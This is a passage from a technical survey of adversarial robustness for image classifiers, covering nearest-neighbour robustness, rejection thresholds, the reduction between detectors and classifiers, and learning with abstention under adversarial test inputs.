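The nearest-neighbour rule also depends on reliable labels. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies the version that takes a majority vote among several nearest examples. If the number of votes stays fixed while the total number of examples grows, the rule's robustness shrinks to zero wherever both labels have positive probability.

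This happens because more data create more places where wrong labels form a majority. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong. A vote among five examples goes wrong less than 1% of the time, so accuracy is high. But as the examples become denser, any small neighbourhood of an input eventually contains many separate groups of five, and in some of them most labels are wrong. An attacker only needs to move the input to one such group. If labels are certain, this problem disappears, and a single neighbour is enough once there are enough examples.

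Wang and colleagues prove that a vote among more neighbors also solves the problem. With n examples of d input values each, the vote becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label, if the number of neighbors k is of order √(d · n · log n). With the constant set to 1, k would be about 41,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Wang and colleagues consider votes of this size impractical.

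As an alternative, they propose pruning the examples and then giving each input the label of its single nearest neighbour. Their algorithm keeps examples whose neighbourhoods agree on a label, then removes as few of the others as possible until no two examples with different labels lie within r of each other. They claim in a theorem that the pruned rule has a robustness of nearly r around the reliable examples, but the proof supports only about r/2. Two examples with different labels just over r apart can both remain after pruning, and the rule switches labels halfway between them.

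Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, drop the fixed radius altogether. They apply the nearest-neighbour construction to the Bayes classifier and describe its robustness at x by the region

V_x = all inputs closer to x than to any support point with the other label.

Every input in V_x gets the same label as x. The region contains the ball of radius r_in(x)/2 around x and can extend much further away from the other class. For example, if one class has its support at 0 on a line and the other at 2, the region around 0 is everything to the left of 1. An input deep inside its class gets a large region even if the classes nearly touch elsewhere, which avoids the fragility of r. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no equally accurate classifier has strictly larger regions around every input, although some classifiers have larger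 ones around particular inputs.

They then ask which learning rules approach this ideal as the number of examples, n, grows. A vote among k neighbours does if k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. If k grows no faster than log n, the vote may not approach the ideal, even though its accuracy still converges to the best possible. This requirement is far milder than the earlier one, since the logarithm of 50,000 is about 11, but both describe how fast k should grow, not what value to use. Rules that weight all examples by a rapidly decaying function of distance, such as a Gaussian, also approach the ideal if the weights narrow slowly enough. Rules that divide the space into cells and take a vote within each cell do not, because cells off the support never receive an example.

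Robust learning also appears to need much less data when the margin between classes is well above the attack radius, at least when a flat boundary can separate them. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) considers classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin of r on each side. For some such data, every learning method has an expected robust error at radius r of at least order d/n, while a standard method has an ordinary error of order 1/n. If the margin exceeds r by a fixed amount, some algorithm achieves a robust error of order 1/n, regardless of d.

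### Searching a web-scale collection

Since 50,000 examples may be too few, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) used billions of photographs from a social media site as the support in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*. Their defence finds the 50 photographs most similar to the input and averages a network's predictions for those photographs, giving more weight to confident predictions and never using the network to classify the input itself.

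The attacker could change an ImageNet photograph by 6% of its Euclidean length and did not know about the search. The table gives accuracy when the attacker computed the perturbation on the defence's own network (a ResNet-50) and on a smaller one (a ResNet-18).

| Image collection | Unaltered | Attack computed on the same network | Attack computed on a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion images, chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
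| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |

Size helped, but relevance seems to have helped more, since the billion images with matching hashtags beat the 50 billion random ones. (The largest collection also used more compressed image descriptions, which may account for part of the difference.)

The defence failed against an attacker with full knowledge of it, but remained effective against attackers who knew the network and had only a much smaller image collection. Much of the protection therefore came from keeping the collection secret, and the factor-of-two guarantee does not require such secrecy.

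The guarantee does not carry over because the search compares images by the internal features of a ResNet-50 rather than by their pixels, and a tiny change in pixels may change those features a lot. Ordinary networks are sensitive to such small changes. Yang and colleagues found that, near photographs from Restricted ImageNet, the outputs of an ordinary ResNet-50 could change over 100 times as fast as those of an adversarially trained one.

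### The size of the network

The nearest-class rule could also serve as a target for a neural network to approximate, which would avoid the search. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* suggests that this can require an enormous network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) bounds the number of parameters a network needs for N training examples with d input values:

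- To be robust on the training examples, order N · d parameters suffice, and at least order √(N · d) are necessary.
- To be robust on new inputs, the number can grow exponentially with d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.
- If the support has dimension k, the number grows exponentially with k instead of d.

For CIFAR-10, N · d is about 150 million, a size ordinary networks can reach, which is consistent with their near-perfect robust accuracy on training images. The paper conjectures that the drop in robust accuracy on new images comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks, not from current training methods, which Yang and colleagues blame.

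The bounds cannot answer this question because they apply to the hardest data of each kind and do not specify the constant in the exponent. With k = 32, a constant of 1 gives about 10^14 parameters, while a constant of 0.1 gives about 25.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show where the extra complexity comes from. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. To separate two circles of radius 1 and 3 while withstanding perturbations of length ε, the boundary has to stay inside a ring that narrows as ε grows, and it needs at least

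π / arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε))

straight segments. That is 3 segments for ε = 0, 8 for ε = 0.9 and 23 for ε = 0.99. In higher dimensions the number of pieces grows exponentially. For spheres of the same radii in 21 dimensions and ε = 0.9, their argument gives about 40 million, after correcting a small slip in the radius used in the proof. However, a small network can produce a large number of pieces. A single layer of 26 neurons can divide a 21-dimensional space into 67 million regions, so the count does not by itself require a large network.

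### When the classes overlap

If the classes are r-separated, a classifier can be robust to perturbations shorter than r without losing accuracy. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) treats the opposite case, in which the data fill the whole space and the two classes overlap. It bounds the distance between the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier and that of the classifier that makes the fewest errors under perturbations of size ε.

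One dimension shows the mechanism. Let the Bayes boundary be at 0, with class 1 more common on the left. Near 0, let class 1 have density a − b₁x and class 0 have density a + b₀x, where b₀ and b₁ are positive. If a classifier switches labels at t, the attacker can cause errors on class 0 up to t + ε and on class 1 down to t − ε. The total error is smallest when the two densities at those points are equal, which gives

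t = ε · (b₁ − b₀)/(b₁ + b₀).

The boundary therefore moves by less than ε, and it does not move at all if the densities are symmetric.

In more dimensions, the curvature of the boundary adds to the shift. Morris and colleagues prove that the shift is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The proof requires the difference between the class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. For smooth boundaries, the constant grows only linearly with the number of dimensions, d. Two of the same researchers had earlier proved a bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is close to 1 when d is in the thousands, even if ε is tiny.

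The result describes where the boundary lies but doesn't establish how many inputs are safe. Because the support fills the space, r_in equals r_unc, and inputs near the boundary remain vulnerable under any classifier. The result also assumes that the classifier can take any shape. Earlier examples in which no classifier is both robust and accurate allow only linear classifiers, and Morris and colleagues regard their theorem as the counterpart for flexible classifiers.

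The bounds extend to finite samples, but the number of examples required grows like ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and only d = 10 input values, C = 2 means about 10^20 examples.

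## Rejecting inputs that lie off the distribution

When the support consists of two points at 0 and 2, the nearest-neighbour construction has to label an input at 0.9, although it resembles neither point. A classifier allowed to reject such inputs can withstand perturbations up to twice as large.

### The guarantee with a rejection threshold

Given an input x′, the system finds the nearest point p in the support of the distribution. If the distance from x′ to p exceeds a chosen threshold η, the system rejects x′. Otherwise, it returns f(p).

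Suppose x lies on the support and the system accepts x′ with a label other than f(x). Then f(p) ≠ f(x), so p is at least r_in(x) from x. Since x′ is within η of p, the triangle inequality gives

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ r_in(x) − η.

The factor-of-two bound, r_in/2, still holds, because rejection does not change the labels the system gives to accepted inputs. A threshold η therefore improves the guarantee only if η is below r_in/2. As η shrinks to zero, the guarantee rises to r_in but no further, because the system always accepts the nearest support point with another label.

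In the two-point example, r_in is 2. The table shows what happens to an input that starts at 0 and moves towards 2.

| Threshold η | Wrong label first possible at | Rejected, though projection would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nothing |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | from 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | from 0.25 to 1 |
| 0 | 2 | everything from 0 to 1 |

The bound is exact here, but on a curved support rejection can give more robustness than the bound guarantees. For the point at the top of the unit circle, with the colours changing 90° away on either side, r_in is 1.41. Under projection alone, an attacker can reach the other colour by moving a distance of only 1, through the centre. A rejection threshold of 0.2 prevents this attack. The nearest accepted point with the other colour is then 1.28 away, slightly more than the guaranteed 1.21.

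The drawback of rejecting inputs, shown in the last column of the table, is that an attacker who only wants a refusal needs a perturbation barely longer than η. Harmless noise can also cause a refusal. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.22. If the support has few dimensions, nearly all of that perturbation points away from it, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.2 would reject the image.

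With a learned generator, the threshold can't be arbitrarily small. If real inputs lie up to η from the generator's range, a lower threshold would reject some of them. With the threshold at η, an accepted input and the original are both within η of their projections, so a changed label requires a perturbation of at least

r_in(p₀) − 2η,

where p₀ is the projection of the original. Jalal and colleagues use the same triangle inequality to analyse Invert-and-Classify, which has a rejection step of this kind. The guarantee is exactly twice the r_in(p₀)/2 − η that projection gives without rejection. To withstand perturbations of length 0.5 when photographs lie up to 0.4 from the range, r_in now has to be 1.3 instead of 1.8.

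Rejection also keeps the unknown search error from weakening the guarantee. The proof requires only that p be within η of the input, which the system can check directly; p need not be the nearest point. A failed search therefore causes an unnecessary rejection rather than a wrong label.

The threshold does not protect against attacks that stay on the support or in the generator's range, where the distance is zero. Invert-and-Classify has a rejection step, but Jalal and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% with such an attack.

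### The same trade in error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code represents each message by a codeword, a string of bits chosen so that any two codewords differ in at least D places. With D = 5, for example, a sender can transmit 00000 for "no" and 11111 for "yes". A receiver who picks the nearest codeword can recover the message after up to two flipped bits, while one who rejects everything except exact codewords can detect up to four flipped bits.

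A receiver can also correct strings within e flips of a codeword and reject the rest. Producing a wrong message then takes at least D − e flips, which is the bound r_in − η with e as the threshold. With D = 5 and e = 1, the receiver corrects one error and detects two or three.

The designer of a code chooses codewords that are far apart, but the data determine the support of a classification problem. Classification is easier in one respect, because the system only needs to recover the right label, not the exact original input, so only the distances between differently labelled points matter.

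### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that rejection can at most double the radius to which a classifier is robust, however the system decides what to reject. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust to radius ε at an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects. Because the detector must label x itself correctly, one that rejects everything does not count as robust.

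From any detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always answers. Given an input x′, it does the following.

1. If the detector accepts x′, return the detector's label.
2. If not, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

This classifier is robust to radius ε/2 wherever the detector is robust to radius ε. Suppose the detector is robust to radius ε at x, and let x′ be within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x′, the label it gives is correct by assumption. If it rejects x′, the search has at least one candidate, namely x. Any candidate is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x, so the detector's label for it is also correct.

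The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It uses the set of inputs that the detector accepts in place of the support, and the search in place of projection. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs, because it returns the detector's answer whenever the detector gives one.

The converse turns a classifier robust to ε/2 into a detector robust to ε. The detector rejects x′ if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of x′. Suppose it accepts an x′ within ε of x. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives the midpoint the same label as x because it is robust to ε/2, and the same label as x′ because the detector accepted x′. So x and x′ have the same label.

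Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof assumes that there is a midpoint between two inputs. If pixel values must be whole numbers and ε is a single step, no two different images are within half a step of each other. Every accurate classifier is then robust to ε/2, but the detector built from it never rejects anything and may misclassify images one step away. The proof is sound for norms on all of R^m, where midpoints exist.

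Turning a classifier into a detector also lowers accuracy, because the detector labels an unaltered input correctly only where the classifier was robust. If the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison were turned into a detector at 16/255, it would correctly label at most 75.28% of unaltered images, down from 93.6%, and reject most of the rest.

### What the cost of the search allows one to conclude

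Tramèr's reduction doesn't turn a good detector into a usable classifier, because the second step of the resulting classifier must find an accepted input inside a ball. When the detector is a neural network, this is an optimisation problem with no efficient general solution.

The reduction uses the trained detector as it is, without further training data. A proof that every robust classifier needs at least a certain number of training examples therefore carries over to detectors at twice the radius. So does a proof that robustness and accuracy conflict for every classifier. (The paper's example of such a conflict gives half the radius, but the theorem gives twice the radius.) Proofs that robust classification takes too much computation do not carry over, because the classifier in the reduction may take unlimited time, so an efficient detector could exist for a problem that has no efficient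 robust classifier.

Tramèr argues that a lack of data, not computation, currently limits the robustness of classifiers. The drop in robust accuracy from training images to new ones fits this view. If it is right, a classifier with record robustness should surprise us nearly as much when it needs an impractical amount of computation as when it is practical. This is a judgement about the field rather than a theorem, since few researchers have tried to gain robustness from unlimited search at test time.

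On this basis, Tramèr examined 14 published detectors. For each one, he added up its rates of ordinary errors, false alarms and missed attacks, and subtracted the total from 100% to get a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy. He then compared that bound with the robust accuracy of the best robust classifier of the time at half the radius. The table shows five of the comparisons.

| Data set and norm | ε | Detector's claim at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
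|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Euclidean | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, maximum | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, maximum | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any known, though sometimes only by a few percentage points. The claim in the first row cannot be true of all perturbations, because a length of 8.9 exceeds the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker can therefore often substitute a different digit.

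Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, and adaptive attacks later broke many of the defences. The reduction could have given researchers reason to doubt the papers' claims earlier, but it can't show by itself that a claim is wrong.

Provable robustness results agree well with the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a radius of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. With both radii doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

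### Perturbations of any size

If the perturbation has no size limit, an attacker can replace an image of a frog with an image of a ship, so the system's output should be judged against the true label of the input it receives rather than the label of the original.

A classifier that must label every input can't guarantee a low error rate by this standard. Suppose every training input is the same point a, and two possible labelling functions agree at a but differ at another point b. Nothing in the training data shows which function is correct. If every test input is b, any fixed answer is wrong every time under one of the two functions, and a coin toss is wrong half the time.

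A rejection threshold would ensure that every accepted input got its true label, however far an attacker had moved it, if we knew the support exactly, f made no errors on it, and true labels never changed within η of it. But a trained classifier makes errors on the support, and an attacker needs only one, which they can submit repeatedly.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) found a way to limit both errors and rejections despite this. They assume two classes and a true labelling function f that belongs to a known family C and stays the same between training and testing. The family has VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers on m input values, d = m + 1.

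The learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and trains a classifier h. An adversary who knows f, h, P and the algorithm then draws n new inputs from P and replaces any number of them with anything. The learner sees the resulting test inputs without labels and decides which to reject.

The guarantee limits wrong answers on the altered test set, but it limits rejections only on the fresh inputs, before the adversary changed them. No guarantee could limit rejections on the altered set, since the adversary may have replaced every input with one whose label nobody could infer. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out that if test inputs come from a distribution Q, the rejection rate on Q is still at most the rate on P plus the statistical distance between P and Q.

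#### Why the learner has to see the test inputs

Suppose f labels the points of one interval on a line positive and all others negative, and every training example is negative. The positive interval could then lie in any gap between the examples. A learner that must choose in advance what to reject can rule out errors only by rejecting every point in those gaps, which includes almost every new input from P.

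A learner that sees the unlabelled test inputs can use a better rule. It rejects any gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers "negative" elsewhere. The positive interval fits inside one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. If an adversary finds a point where "negative" is wrong and submits it a thousand times, the gap becomes crowded and the learner rejects it.

#### The algorithm

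Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to any family C with finite VC dimension. It takes a target error rate e and starts with a classifier h from C that fits all the training labels.

1. Among the members of C that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
2. If they disagree on no more than a share e of the test inputs, stop.
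3. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to the first step.

The true function f agrees with h on the training inputs, so it is always a candidate in the first step. When the algorithm stops, h therefore disagrees with f, and so errs, on at most a fraction e of the remaining test inputs. Each round rejects more than a fraction e of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/e rounds.

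Rejections stay rare because the algorithm never rejects a training input. Fresh inputs from P resemble the training inputs, and a rule built from so few members of C can't accept all of the latter while rejecting many of the former. With high probability, the share of fresh inputs rejected is at most about 2d · log₂(2n)/(e · n). Errors and rejections balance at

e = √(2d · log₂(2n)/n).

For d = 10 and n = 100,000, both are at most about 6%. In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from P, the error is of order d/n instead of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable for some families, and that the learner needs many unlabelled test inputs as well as many training examples.

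The assumption that f belongs to C also matters. If the best member of C is wrong on 1% of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee error and rejection rates both below 3.5%.

These rates are far from useful for images. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 has VC dimension d = 3,073, and with 50,000 training images the formula gives a value above 100%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 15 million labelled images and as many test images. Neural networks typically have much larger VC dimensions.

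Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 copies of each example, with one pixel slightly changed in each copy. A second classifier, trained to tell training inputs from test inputs, allowed the method to reject these copies while keeping most ordinary letters. The copies fooled a standard method that decided what to reject without seeing the test set. However, thousands of near-identical images are easy to spot, and the theorem does not cover the simplified version, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler attacks.

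### Later guarantees

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, add a fixed penalty to the loss for each rejection instead of counting rejections separately. The expected loss then exceeds the usual bound by at most that penalty times the share of adversarial inputs.

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the member of C with the fewest errors on given data, which can be computationally intractable even for simple families. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that accepting or rejecting the test set as a whole is no easier than rejecting individual inputs, if the training distribution can be anything. An efficient algorithm for either task yields an efficient algorithm for the other. For linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as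 hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. This difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for the labels of chosen inputs before the test begins.

It also eases when the training distribution has a simple form. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm for linear classifiers with Gaussian training data. For any fixed error rate, its running time is polynomial in the number of input values. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends such results to richer families, including any function of a fixed number of linear classifiers. These proofs allow arbitrary test inputs, but they require training distributions that photographs don't follow.

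#### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must answer each input before seeing the rest of the test set. In the online version of the problem, T inputs arrive in sequence, and an adversary may insert any number of them among draws from P. For each input, the learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but abstaining does so only on inputs drawn from P.

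*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that knows P can guarantee at most d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes and an average of at most two wrongful abstentions. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 inputs, the bound is about 480 mistakes.

Not knowing P makes the problem much harder. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that some families with d = 1 force order √T mistakes and wrongful abstentions in total. Their adversary divides time into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution, and randomly picks one to be the honest block. The learner can't tell which block is honest, so each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of being wrongful, and each answer has a similar chance of being wrong. Over T inputs, this adds up to order √T.

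*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every family with finite VC dimension when P is unknown. Under this guarantee, mistakes and wrongful abstentions both grow like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Blanchard and colleagues then reduced both to order √(dT) and proved that this is the best possible balance. In the example with a million inputs, √(dT) is about 3,200.

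The last two results assume that the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. An attacker who adapts to the learner's answers is closer to the threat in adversarial robustness, but guarantees for that case need more structure. For linear classifiers on p input values, the bound of Blanchard and colleagues in the adaptive case includes a term of order p⁵, about 3 × 10¹⁷ for CIFAR-10.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) uses a different method that also handles adaptive attackers and allows arbitrary labels. It compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best member of the family. The method covers neural networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. For linear classifiers, the bound on wrongful abstentions contains a term of order p² · log p · (log T)². If the constant were 1, that term alone would exceed T, the number of inputs, for CIFAR-10 until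 T reached about 50 billion.
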